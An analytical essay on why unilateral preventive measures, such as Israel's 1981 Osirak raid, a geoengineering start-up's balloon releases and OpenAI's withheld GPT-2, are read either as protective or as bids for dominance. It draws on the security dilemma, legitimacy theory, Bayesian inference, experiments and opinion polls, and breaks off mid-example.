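# When preventive safety measures by one actor look like bids for dominance

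## What preventive action is and why its motive is disputed

Preventive action is a step against a danger that may arise later, taken before any attack or accident is imminent. States take such steps against each other's weapons programmes, and companies and private groups now take them against global warming or the misuse of artificial intelligence. An actor that takes such a step alone nearly always makes a protective claim, which is that it acts to prevent harm and not to gain power. Others often reply that it is serving itself, and the act alone may be consistent with either motive.

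On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Two days later the Israeli government said in a statement, *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), that Iraq meant the reactor to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel. The opposition Labor Party accused the prime minister, Menachem Begin, of timing the raid for an election three weeks away, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*.

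In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States, the German broadcaster DW reported. The gas forms particles high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight. The firm wants to lower the planet's temperature, and it sells "cooling credits" for the releases. When the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the firm in April 2025, the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, objected that people "supported by venture capitalists" were polluting the air to sell credits, according to the climate website SRM360.

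In February 2019 the AI developer OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version of it. The company said people might use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to win publicity.

### Prevention and pre-emption

Pre-emptive action answers an attack that the actor believes is about to begin. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy writes that pre-emptive and preventive action differ in purpose as well as timing. A state that acts pre-emptively does not want war but thinks it has no choice and hopes to gain by moving first, while a state that acts preventively wants to fight now because it expects to be weaker later.

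Levy counts the Osirak raid as prevention, and the Israeli government's own argument supports the label. The government said that the reactor would start up in July or September 1981, and that bombing it once it was working would have spread deadly fallout over Baghdad. It did not say that Iraq would attack on those dates. Delegates who debated the raid at the United Nations still used the phrase "pre-emptive strike", some of them adding "so-called". The choice of word matters because audiences forgive a first strike more readily when the enemy is about to attack.

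Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for military force used to counter an adverse shift in military power. Other scholars also include responses to threats to a state's prestige or to the international order, but Levy objects that such broad definitions cover too many different things for anyone to explain their causes. Only a broad definition covers the balloons and the language model, because neither case involves a growing rival army. The narrow definition still helps to show that power is openly the aim in the military case. A state that strikes preventively seeks safety by keeping another state weaker than it would otherwise become. Because it seeks both safety and power, it is more useful to ask how much power it sought and for what purpose than to ask which of the two it wanted.

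Evidence is also scarcer for prevention than for pre-emption. Outsiders can see troops massing at a border, but a preventive actor relies on a forecast, and if the action succeeds, nobody can check that forecast. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, for example, nobody could observe what Iraq would have done with it.

Two other parties matter to the dispute. The target is the party whose freedom or capability the measure limits, such as Iraq in the first case or the researchers who could not obtain the full model in the third. The audience is the third parties who judge the measure, such as other states, courts, publics and competitors. Members of an audience may see themselves as future targets. In the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, 2284th Meeting* (1981), the delegates of the Philippines and Panama defended developing countries' right to nuclear energy.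 Yemen's delegate said that every Arab country would feel insecure from then on, and that Israel might next attack a textile factory and call it self-defence.

### The security dilemma

Yemen's complaint is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps that one party takes to be safer make others less safe. John Herz, a political scientist, described it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In his account, groups that live side by side with no authority above them have reason to fear attack, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new grounds for fear, even if no group wants conquest.

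*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares a householder who puts bars on the windows with a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping. The bars alarm only burglars, but the navy can threaten other states because the same ships can raid a coast, cut off trade or isolate a colony. Between the world wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald assured Japan that nobody wanted it to be insecure. Jervis accepts the assurance but considers it irrelevant, because the problem was the effect of British policy on Japan rather than Britain's intentions.

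The security dilemma only partly fits Osirak. Jervis describes harm that is a side effect, but Israel meant to take a capability away from Iraq. The raid was therefore coercion towards Iraq, even if Israel acted out of fear. For Yemen and the other onlookers, the raid was like the navy, a means of protection that could one day be used against them.

Actors who do not see the dilemma tend to misread the protests it causes. At the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the treaty that created NATO, the Western military alliance, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that a nation which felt threatened by the treaty was showing a guilty conscience. Jervis explains that such actors are sure their own arms are defensive, assume that others know this too, and conclude that anyone who objects must be aggressive.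 An actor who thinks this way cannot learn anything from a target's complaint. The opposite mistake is also harmful. Britain in the 1930s was so alert to the fears of others that it treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the existing order. The dilemma is therefore a reason to take a target's fear seriously, but it does not show that either side is harmless.

### Social and normative legitimacy

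An actor that claims its actions are protective asks others to accept them. This raises two questions: whether those affected believe the actor has the right to do what it does (social legitimacy), and whether it actually has that right, whatever people believe (normative legitimacy). The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane draw this distinction for bodies such as the World Trade Organization in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They write that people who argue over the WTO's legitimacy usually disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many others believe it does.

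Research on organisations deals mainly with the social kind of legitimacy. *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* (Siraz et al., 2022) adopts the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition of legitimacy as the degree to which people find something acceptable, desirable or appropriate within their shared norms and beliefs. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three kinds by their source. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's own interest, as when a government accepts a seller of cooling particles because it expects milder summers. Moral legitimacy comes from the audience's belief that the conduct is right, though that belief can be mistaken. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, and airport screening has it because most travellers no longer think to question it.

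A measure can therefore have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Most Americans supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Levy notes that US leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a primary rationale for it. Inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme. Insofar as the right to invade depended on that danger, the United States had no such right, although most of its public believed it did.

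Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows how an action could be morally defensible yet lack social legitimacy. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, and the UN Security Council's voting record (1981) lists all fifteen members in favour, including the United States. The raid had almost no social legitimacy among governments. But suppose that Iraq would soon have had a bomb and used it, and that neither inspections nor an embargo could have prevented this. Israel would then have had a serious case for its right to act, even with the whole Council against it. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that the consent of states is enough to make an institution legitimate, partly because many states are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights. The same doubt applies to condemnation by states. The vote was weighty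 evidence about the law, but it did not settle whether the raid was morally justified.

Buchanan and Keohane write about institutions that issue rules. A single air raid is not an institution, but Israel announced a rule along with it. The government declared that it would let no enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people, and Begin told reporters that Israel would destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. For Buchanan and Keohane, ruling means making rules and penalizing disobedience, so the question of a right to rule arises. They also hold that an institution can deserve support without being fully just, because people disagree about justice and progress towards it needs working institutions. By analogy, a preventive actor would not lose its standing merely because its motives were mixed.

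### Three charges and the evidence each one needs

Critics of preventive measures often fail to separate three charges: that the danger is invented, that the danger is real but the actor also benefits, and that the motive is pure but nobody gave the actor the right to act. Answering each charge takes different evidence. In the Security Council on 16 June 1981, Niger's delegate said that the Iraqi bomb existed only in the imagination of Israel's leaders, and immediately concluded that the raid came from "a clear will to dominate". The second claim does not follow from the first, because leaders can sincerely fear a danger that does not exist, and the security dilemma makes such fear more likely.

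The charge that a danger was invented must be answered with facts about the danger itself. For Osirak, the relevant facts were the reactor's design, fuel and timetable, and the reach of the inspections. Niger cited France, which had supplied the reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected it. Israel cited sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt" but did not name them, so outsiders had nothing to examine. Mordechai Gur, a retired general who spoke for the Labor Party, made a milder charge, saying that by his information the reactor was further from completion than Begin had said.

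An actor's motive doesn't show whether it is right about a danger, since a greedy actor may be right and a selfless one wrong. The outcome doesn't always show this either. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. One would expect that result if the company had exaggerated the danger, if its forecast had been reasonable but mistaken, or if the delayed release had given others time to prepare.

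Showing that an actor took preventive action for its own gain requires evidence about what it would have done with nothing to gain. During the Israeli election campaign, a poll just before the raid gave Labor 43 seats in parliament and Begin's Likud party 42. JTA's *Latest Poll Shows Likud Well Ahead of Labor Party* (1981) reported that the next poll, not yet published, was expected to show Likud with 46 or 47 and Labor with 40. That later gain is weak evidence that the raid was meant to win votes, and polls differed. Time magazine's *Attack* reported suspicion of Begin both inside and outside Israel, but also that Likud had moved ahead partly because of his tough stance on Syrian missiles in Lebanon.

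Begin denied any partisan aim. *Striking Osirak*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, says he admitted that the election had affected the timing, because he feared that Labor's leader, Shimon Peres, would shelve the raid if he won. That would make the timing part of the raid's protective purpose. But Gur argued that even if Begin had lost, he would have stayed in office for several months after the vote and could have ordered the raid then. Fear of Peres does not explain the hurry if Gur was right about the reactor's progress, but waiting carried a real risk if Begin was right that the reactor might start up in July. The dispute over motive therefore depends partly on the dispute over the danger, although the two are separate questions.

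Preventive measures can also bring an actor lasting advantage. In 1981, Guyana's delegate to the UN Security Council accused Israel of seeking to keep a nuclear monopoly in the Middle East (*Security Council Official Records, 2286th Meeting*). Attempts to cool the climate raise similar suspicions. Lazard judges in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and private firms increasingly appear to pursue such technologies for a strategic edge. Young reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) that Stardust, a start-up developing reflective particles, has raised $75 million and wants governments as its customers. Global warming is real whatever the motives for these efforts.

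Accusers also have interests. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* contrasted the agency's pursuit of Make Sunsets, a two-person firm, with its gentler treatment of big industry.

The third charge can be made even if the actor is right about the danger and truthful about its motive. The Philippine delegate made it in nearly this form, saying that even if the reactor was designed to make bombs and was about to start up, his government would find Israel's reasons extremely hard to accept. He added that if Israel was so sure of the danger, it could have asked an international body to verify it. Guyana's delegate denied that any state could hold a "power of veto" over its neighbours' projects on the grounds of its own security.

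The claim to such a veto is old. Jervis quotes a historian's summary of how Metternich, the Austrian statesman, justified supervising the Italian states in the nineteenth century. In that summary, a false step inside one state may disturb another, so every great power has a duty to supervise the smaller ones to protect everyone's independence. Metternich may have believed this, but the Italian states would still have had reason to question Austria's right to supervise them.

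Relevant evidence on that question would be a law that permits the act, the consent of those it affects, a mandate from a body they recognise, or the actor's readiness to live under the same rule. Proof of sincerity would not answer it. Israel was open to criticism on the last kind of evidence because Iraq had signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and accepted inspection, while Israel, as several delegates pointed out, had not signed. Israel's defenders did address the question by arguing that a state needs nobody's permission to defend itself. Gur, although he criticised the timing, said that the raid fell fully within Israel's right to self-defence.

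Make Sunsets had no comparable right to invoke in Mexico. *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (de la Garza, 2023) reports that the Mexican government announced a ban after the first launches, and that the firm halted its work there until it could collaborate with officials. OpenAI's right to withhold its model was clearer, because a developer has no general duty to publish what it builds. The company's critics therefore had more to gain from disputing the danger or the motive than from disputing that right.

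## How observers infer motive from a protective act

Observers cannot see what an actor would have done with nothing to gain, so they infer motive by asking what kind of actor would have been likely to do what this one did. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much they can infer this way and why a sincere protective act can make a fair-minded observer more suspicious.

### Bayes' rule applied to a preventive step

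Imagine two types of actor. A protective actor would drop the measure if the danger disappeared. A dominance-seeker would still want it, for the power it brings. Most real actors mix these motives, but two pure types are enough to show how evidence moves belief. For them, Bayes' rule reads:

P(protective | step) = P(step | protective) × P(protective) ÷ [P(step | protective) × P(protective) + P(step | dominance) × P(dominance)]

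P(protective) is the observer's belief, before the step, that the actor is protective, and P(step | protective) is the chance that a protective actor would take the step. Suppose the observer starts with even odds and expects 60% of protective actors and 90% of dominance-seekers to take it, since dominance-seekers have the gain in power as a reason in addition to any danger. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the denominator is 0.30 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.75, so the observer's belief that the actor is protective falls from 50% to 40%. It falls even though most protective actors would take the step, because dominance-seekers are more likely to take it.

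An actor can also attach a feature to the measure, such as an expiry date or outside inspection. Suppose that among actors who take the measure, 40% of the protective ones accept the feature but only 10% of the dominance-seekers do. The calculation is easiest with counts, starting with a hundred actors of each type.

| | Protective actors | Dominance-seekers | Share protective |
|---|---|---|---|
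| Before the step | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Take the step | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Take it and accept the feature | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Take it and refuse the feature | 36 | 81 | 31% |

If the actor accepts the feature, an observer's belief that the motive is protective rises from 40% to about 73%. If the actor refuses, belief falls only to 31%, because most protective actors also refuse. Critics who treat a refusal as proof of bad faith therefore overstate their case.

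Only the ratio between the rates at which protective actors and dominance-seekers would accept a feature matters. A ruinously expensive feature that 10% of each type would accept leaves belief in a protective motive at 40%. An observer should therefore ask how much less a dominance-seeker would want the preventive measure as designed. A costly signal conveys intent because an actor with the opposite intent would find it too burdensome. It loses value as others learn to copy it. If dominance-seekers see that audiences reward the feature and 30% of them start to accept it, belief reaches only 47%.

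Israel's raid on Osirak shows how hard it can be to infer motive from a protective act. A government that feared an Iraqi bomb and a government that wanted to stay the only nuclear power in the region would both have bombed the reactor, so the raid alone was weak evidence for either motive. The charge that Israel sought a monopoly would have been much less convincing if Israel had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a frightened state that wanted a last-resort deterrent would also have refused to join. Israel's absence from the treaty was therefore some evidence of a wish for dominance, but weaker evidence than its critics took it to be.

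Two observers who agree about everything else can still reach different conclusions because their prior beliefs differ. An observer who gives the actor only a 10% chance of being protective, and who sees both the step and the feature, ends at about 23%. One who starts at 90% ends at 96%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. To persuade the first observer, the actor would have to add more features that each provide independent evidence. Publishing an inspection report, for example, adds little to the evidence from admitting the inspectors, because an actor willing to admit them has little reason to withhold their report.

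Observers also have to estimate the 60% and the 90% from their theories of how states or companies behave, because they have no table of past cases to consult. Much of the disagreement over a preventive act is about those theories.

### When defensive means differ from offensive ones

The two types are easiest to tell apart when protection and conquest call for different equipment. Jervis made this point central to his 1978 article on the security dilemma. He defined a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. A fixed fortress fits this definition fairly well. If such weapons work, a state that wants only safety can buy them, but a state that wants conquest has to buy something else, which warns its neighbours.

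Jervis combined this with a second variable, whether attack or defence has the military advantage, to get four situations. The worst is when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures look alike, since every state then has to arm in ways that threaten the others. The safest is when defence has the advantage and the postures look different. If attack has the advantage but the postures look different, states can at least recognise an aggressor. If defence has the advantage but the postures look alike, the dilemma remains but is milder because no one needs to strike first.

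Weapons seldom fit neatly into offensive and defensive categories. In 1973 Egypt used ground-based anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive, to shield troops attacking across the Suez Canal. A peaceful state may also need offensive forces to rescue an ally or retake lost territory.

Preventive action is hard to recognize as protective because it usually works by taking a capability away from someone else. Shelters and air defences would have protected Israelis without touching Iraq, but no shelter could have made a nuclear attack tolerable. A protective government that believed Iraq was building a bomb therefore had reason to bomb its reactor, just as an aggressive one would. Make Sunsets, which releases sunlight-reflecting particles, faces a similar difficulty because nobody can use them to cool only a consenting country. A developer that withholds an AI model can more easily show its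 intent, because it can also give up its own use of the model, which a developer seeking an advantage would be reluctant to do.

A state's motive affects how the other side should respond. The political scientist Charles Glaser separates greedy states, which want more than security, from insecure ones, which arm out of fear. In *Fear Factor* (2024), he writes that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, which for the United States facing China or Russia would mean strengthening its military advantages and showing resolve. If the other state is merely insecure, the same measures can confirm its fears. An observer who misreads motive can therefore fail to deter a greedy state or frighten an insecure one, and the 73% in the worked example still leaves a 27% chance of being wrong.

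### How much trust is enough

Political scientist Andrew Kydd asked how sure a state must be of another's motives before it can safely cooperate. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust as the belief that another state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A security-seeking state wants to cooperate if the other side will, while an expansionist state wants to exploit the other side whatever it does.

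In a simplified version with invented payoffs, a security-seeker values mutual restraint at 4, arming while the other side holds back at 3, mutual arming at 2, and holding back while the other side arms at 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other side is trustworthy and will hold back. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and arming yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. The observer in the worked example should therefore arm after seeing the bare preventive step, which left *p* at 40%, and hold back after seeing the step with the feature attached.

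The threshold depends on what the observer stands to lose. If being exploited is worse for the observer, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0, the observer needs a trust level of about 86%, and 73% is no longer enough. This is one reason a target may resist a measure that distant governments accept. Both may hold the same belief about the actor's motive, but the target would suffer more if that belief were wrong.

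Kydd then adds an earlier round with smaller stakes, in which one side can make a gesture. The gesture has to be large enough that an expansionist would not make it merely to lull the other side, and small enough that a security-seeker can survive if the other side takes advantage. Suppose an expansionist could gain 10 by catching a trusting neighbour off guard. It would willingly give up 2 for that gain, so observers could learn nothing about its motive from a concession of that size. They could learn something if it gave up 12, provided a security-seeker would value lasting cooperation enough to make the same sacrifice. Kydd interprets the end of the Cold War this way. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more missiles than the United States did in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, and in December 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. A Soviet government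 bent on expansion in Europe would have found these steps very hard to accept.

In the model, reassurance can fail if each side starts out almost certain that the other is expansionist, because no gesture is then both safe enough to make and large enough to convince. In laboratory versions of the game, players cooperated less often than the model predicts, and the chance of reassurance depended heavily on how much trust they began with. This is a problem for preventive action, which actors tend to take against parties they already distrust.

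### Experiments on how people judge intent

Bayes' rule describes what a careful observer should conclude. Experiments can test whether real people reason in a similar way, and many of these experiments concern the United States and China.

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports parallel survey experiments in China and the United States that compared how each public saw the other. Respondents in both countries showed thinking consistent with the security dilemma, and Chinese respondents showed more of it. The experiments also tested a common remedy, having people look at the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed respondents' policy preferences, but often towards escalation.

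The result makes sense because someone who already believes that the rival is hostile will imagine hostile thoughts when taking the rival's perspective. The three researchers conclude that perspective-taking can backfire when people feel that their country's identity or goals are under threat. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for the US military on strategic competition with China, likewise calls perspective-taking necessary but subject to bias. Abbe writes that American observers tend to project their own outlook onto others, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial.

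The effect of perspective-taking is not always bad. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves gave 6,292 respondents prompts to imagine themselves in another country's position before judging an international agreement. The prompts modestly raised support for cooperation on both climate change and nuclear non-proliferation, with either China or India as the partner, but only among people with weak attachments to a political party. Empathy may have helped here because judging a proposed agreement is less demanding than forgiving a military threat.

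*How Intractable Is the Security Dilemma?* (Bell and Quek 2025) tests Jervis's idea more directly. It surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted some respondents to consider things that theorists expect to calm fear, including the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. A sentence in a questionnaire is a weak treatment, however, and a state that dismantled its bombers and built fortresses might achieve more. The finding still undermines the hope that an actor can reassure a wary public by explaining that its measure is defensive.

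People also judge a proposal by who makes it. In the 1980s the Stanford psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues described one plan for nuclear arms reduction to American passers-by, changing only its stated source. When they credited the plan to President Ronald Reagan, about 90% thought it favourable to the United States or even-handed. The figure was about 80% when they credited it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they credited it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, in which people value an offer less because an adversary made it.

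Some of that drop may be sound reasoning. A citizen who cannot check the details of an arms plan may sensibly suspect that a rival would offer only terms that suit it, and under Bayes' rule the author's identity can count as evidence. But Ifat Maoz, Ross and colleagues found in 2002 that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli government peace plan lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it. They could have asked what the terms would do for Israel, but they seem to have relied on the label instead. An actor that says it is acting protectively may therefore win less trust for a safeguard it designs itself than for the same safeguard from a neutral author.

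A cabinet or committee may be no better than an individual at avoiding such errors. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and colleagues ran three large group experiments on biases that include reactive devaluation and the habit of seeing intention behind other people's acts. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups that decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones.

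In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that small groups gave higher initial estimates of an adversary's resolve (its willingness to fight on) than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived. First impressions sometimes had more influence than any later signal, even a costly one. This finding applies to motive only by analogy. If it does apply, an actor that announces a preventive measure and adds safeguards a month later may have lost its best chance to persuade observers.

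Senders also overestimate how well others understand them. In three controlled experiments published in 2016, Quek randomly assigned some players high resolve. These players were more willing to give up resources to prove it, as theory predicts, but the players who saw the signal did not back down as the senders expected. By contrast, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in 2018 that costly signals did affect how members of the Israeli parliament judged resolve, though how far each member believed a signal depended on foreign-policy outlook and not on military or political experience. The likelihoods in Bayes' rule therefore vary between observers who see the same signal.

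Power also distorts the actor's own judgement. *The Damocles Delusion*, by Caleb Pomeroy, reports that people see more threats when they feel their own country is powerful. In a US experiment, rising power increased perceived threat compared with declining power. In American foreign-policy documents from the Cold War, a sense of US strength went with greater fear of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. Observers often take a strong actor's talk of danger as a pretext because they assume the strong have little to fear. If Pomeroy is right, a powerful actor may honestly believe in a danger that outsiders find implausible.

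### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Participants in experiments judge invented cases, but the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how governments had judged the intentions of real adversaries. *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She examined which indicators people cited when assessing intentions, and whether their assessments changed when those indicators did.

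When judging intentions, intelligence organisations gave most weight to the adversary's military forces, which they had the staff and methods to count, while political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side in person. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote privately that he thought Hitler could be relied upon to keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev shaped his view more than any count of missiles did, and his impression held up much better than Chamberlain's.

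Leaders in the same government could also draw opposite conclusions from the same conduct. When the Soviet Union sent arms and advisers to the Horn of Africa in the late 1970s, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw this as part of an expansionist design, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviets were exploiting a local opportunity. Because the two men held different theories of Soviet behaviour, they disagreed about how likely each motive was to produce a given action, and further news from Africa did little to narrow their disagreement.

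Three cases cannot show how often leaders err, and archives record what officials wrote more fully than what they thought. Still, the pattern is a problem for any actor that hopes one well-chosen feature will settle how others see it. An intelligence service that counts only capabilities may ignore a promise, and a president may ignore a change in capabilities because of a bad meeting.

### Polls on the war on terrorism and Iraq

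Opinion surveys provide broader evidence of how audiences interpret protective claims. Pew Research Center's *A Year After Iraq War* (2004) surveyed people in nine countries about the United States between 19 February and 3 March 2004, almost a year after the invasion of Iraq. It interviewed about 500 people each in Britain, France and Germany, and at least 1,000 in each of the other six countries. The sample was entirely urban in Morocco and mostly urban in Pakistan.

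Pew asked whether the US-led war on terrorism was a sincere effort to reduce international terrorism. Germans doubted its sincerity by 65% to 29%, and the French by 61% to 35%. In Pakistan, 58% called it insincere and 6% sincere. Among the British, 51% considered it sincere, as did 67% of Americans.

Those who had doubts then heard a list of other possible motives. The share of all respondents who considered control of Middle Eastern oil an important reason was 71% in Jordan, 64% in Turkey, 63% in Morocco, 60% in Germany, 58% in France, 54% in Pakistan, 51% in Russia, 33% in Britain and 18% in the United States. The share who saw world domination as a motive was 61% in Jordan and Turkey, 60% in Morocco, 53% in France and 47% in Germany. In Jordan, about as many people named the protection of Israel as named oil.

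The design of the questions hides mixed judgements. A respondent who thought that the United States sincerely wanted to stop terrorists and also wanted oil would have answered the first question by saying it was sincere, and would not have been asked the second. The figures probably understate how many people saw some self-interest, and they make opinion look more neatly divided than it was.

Pew Research Center asked why American and British leaders had claimed before the war that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. In France 82% said the leaders had mostly lied to provide a reason for invading, as did 69% in Germany and Jordan, 66% in Turkey and 61% in Russia. Britons were more likely to blame bad intelligence than lying, by 48% to 41%, as were Americans, by 49% to 31%. Given the same failure to find the weapons, publics whose governments had led the invasion were readier to see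 an honest mistake than publics elsewhere. This difference could reflect different prior beliefs, as Bayes' rule predicts, or a reluctance to think ill of one's own side, and a poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Polls on the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and said they did so partly to stop it from getting a nuclear weapon. Pollsters soon asked about the war in many countries, but few asked about motive.

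In a German survey conducted in the last week of March, GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, presented 2,492 people with possible aims of the war and let them accept as many as they liked. Of the respondents, 82% accepted access to oil as an aim, 75% the overthrow of the Iranian government, 68% the destruction of long-range missiles and 61% the prevention of nuclear weapons. 47% agreed that the war served to distract from political problems at home, and 53% did not.

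Since 82% of the respondents believed in the oil motive and 61% in the nuclear one, at least 43% must have believed in both. Many Germans therefore saw the attack as both protective and self-interested. Only 28% thought that it was justified as a preventive measure, so at least 33% of the sample accepted that it aimed to stop an Iranian bomb but still did not call it justified.

American polls show how much the answers depend on the form of the question. *Perceptions And Concerns About Trump's War Against Iran* (Cousens and Toufanian, 2026) reported on a mid-March survey of registered voters. Asked to pick President Donald Trump's top three reasons for the war, 40% chose oil and other resources, 40% a wish to distract from other issues, and 38% a real belief that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes posed an imminent threat. The three-choice limit meant respondents could leave out motives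 they also believed in, which lowers these figures relative to the German ones for reasons unrelated to national opinion. The firm behind the survey also tests messages critical of Trump, so its choice of options calls for some caution.

Another poll, on 6–8 March, asked 1,272 likely voters whether Trump was "at least partly motivated" by a desire to distract from the scandal over Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The Source's *Poll Shows Public Mostly Believe Trump's Iran Attack Is Distraction From Epstein* (2026) reports that 52% said yes, 40% said no and 8% were unsure. Zeteo, a left-wing website that helped commission the poll, reported in its headline that most Americans believed Trump had launched the war to cover up the scandal. The headline omitted "partly", which had left open the possibility that respondents also believed in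 the nuclear danger. According to The News' *Half of Americans believe Trump bombed Iran because of Epstein files*, 81% of Democrats thought the war was a deliberate distraction, compared with 26% of Republicans.

Gallup International polled people in more countries, but the published results cover blame and allegiance, not motive. The News' *Global poll shows widespread neutrality and anxiety over Iran conflict* (2026) reports on a version of the survey in 15 countries, where 60% of respondents supported neither side, 16% supported the United States and Israel, and 16% supported Iran. It reports that 44% held the United States and Israel equally responsible for starting the war, 24% blamed the United States alone, 12% blamed Israel alone and 15% blamed Iran. The newspaper added the first three of these blame figures to conclude that 80% held the attackers responsible.

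That sum may rest on a misreading. Gallup Pakistan's *World opinion on host of questions regarding Iran War* (2026), a note from Gallup International's affiliate on a 17-country version of the poll, gives the most common answer as "both sides are responsible". If "both" meant the attackers and Iran, the 44% blamed both sides, and only 36% blamed the United States or Israel alone. On either reading, a person can blame a government for starting a war and still believe it acted out of fear.

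Pew also did not ask about motive in its surveys on the Iran war. *Israelis, Palestinians, Americans See War in Iran Differently* reports whether respondents thought the attack was the right decision and what they expected to follow from it. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 75% of people in Israel thought the United States had made the right decision, compared with 38% in the United States and 2% in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Within Israel, 87% of Jewish respondents approved of Israel's own decision to attack, compared with 19% of Arab respondents.

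Forecasts of the war's effects differed in a similar way. Among Israeli Jews, 58% expected the war to make an Iranian nuclear weapon less likely, compared with 26% of Israeli Arabs. Palestinians who had a view thought, by more than two to one, that it would make such a weapon more likely. People who disagree this much about whether a measure protects anyone will also disagree about whether it was meant to.

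The American data suggest that observers' judgments of motive depended largely on whether they trusted the actor. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews the main US polls from the war's first two months. In one early poll, 61% of respondents called Iran a real threat to national security. But in another, 59% said that it had posed no "imminent military threat", and 62% of the same sample thought the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. Support never rose in response to anything the government said or did, and majority opinion was in place almost from the first day.

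Ramsay and Gallagher also cite a survey that asked how much people trusted Trump's decisions on nuclear weapons, military force abroad and relations with adversaries. The answers differed by no more than a point or two. Respondents seem to have relied on their general opinion of the president rather than the facts of each field.

But prior opinion of the actor cannot fully explain how observers judge an act. DW reports that about 60% of Germans considered the attack on Iran unjustified in early March, while 72% had rejected the US attack on Venezuela two months earlier, under the same president. A difference in the danger, the target or the stated aim must have mattered to some people, unless the gap arose from the timing or wording of the polls.

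People may infer bad motives from a government's acts because they already distrust it, or they may come to distrust it because they inferred bad motives. A poll cannot show which came first, because it measures what people believe at one moment. Pew Research Center found in 2004 that in every country except Jordan, those who thought the United States ignored their country's interests also tended to dislike it, which fits both accounts. Comparing polls over time does not settle the cause either. Ipsos' *Global attitudes to the war in Iran* reports that between autumn 2025 and April 2026 the share of people who expected the United States to have a positive influence on the world fell in 27 of 29 countries. The war may have caused much of that fall, but Ramsay and Gallagher warn that tariffs and the violent enforcement of immigration law make the war's effect on Trump's ratings impossible to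 isolate, and foreign publics had seen news of both.

Majority opinion cannot establish what the motive was. Neither the 82% of Germans who named oil nor the 38% of American voters who believed that Trump felt threatened had access to the discussions in Washington. To learn which features of a measure change people's minds, researchers have to describe the same act to randomly chosen groups and vary one feature at a time, as they have done with United Nations approval for the use of force.

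## Why a target fears the protector when power is shifting

A target may believe that a preventive actor is sincere and still have good reason to fear it. One reason is the commitment problem, which arises when an actor cannot make a promise believable because it will later benefit from breaking it. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 how this problem can drive two rational states to war even though a deal would leave both better off, and Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. This can happen when one state is losing power and the other cannot credibly promise not to take advantage of that later, even if neither hates the other or misjudges its strength.

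### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1, such as a year's revenue from an oilfield, in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7, but a war in the second period with probability only 0.3. War costs each side 0.1, and a war now would settle who gets the prize in both periods.

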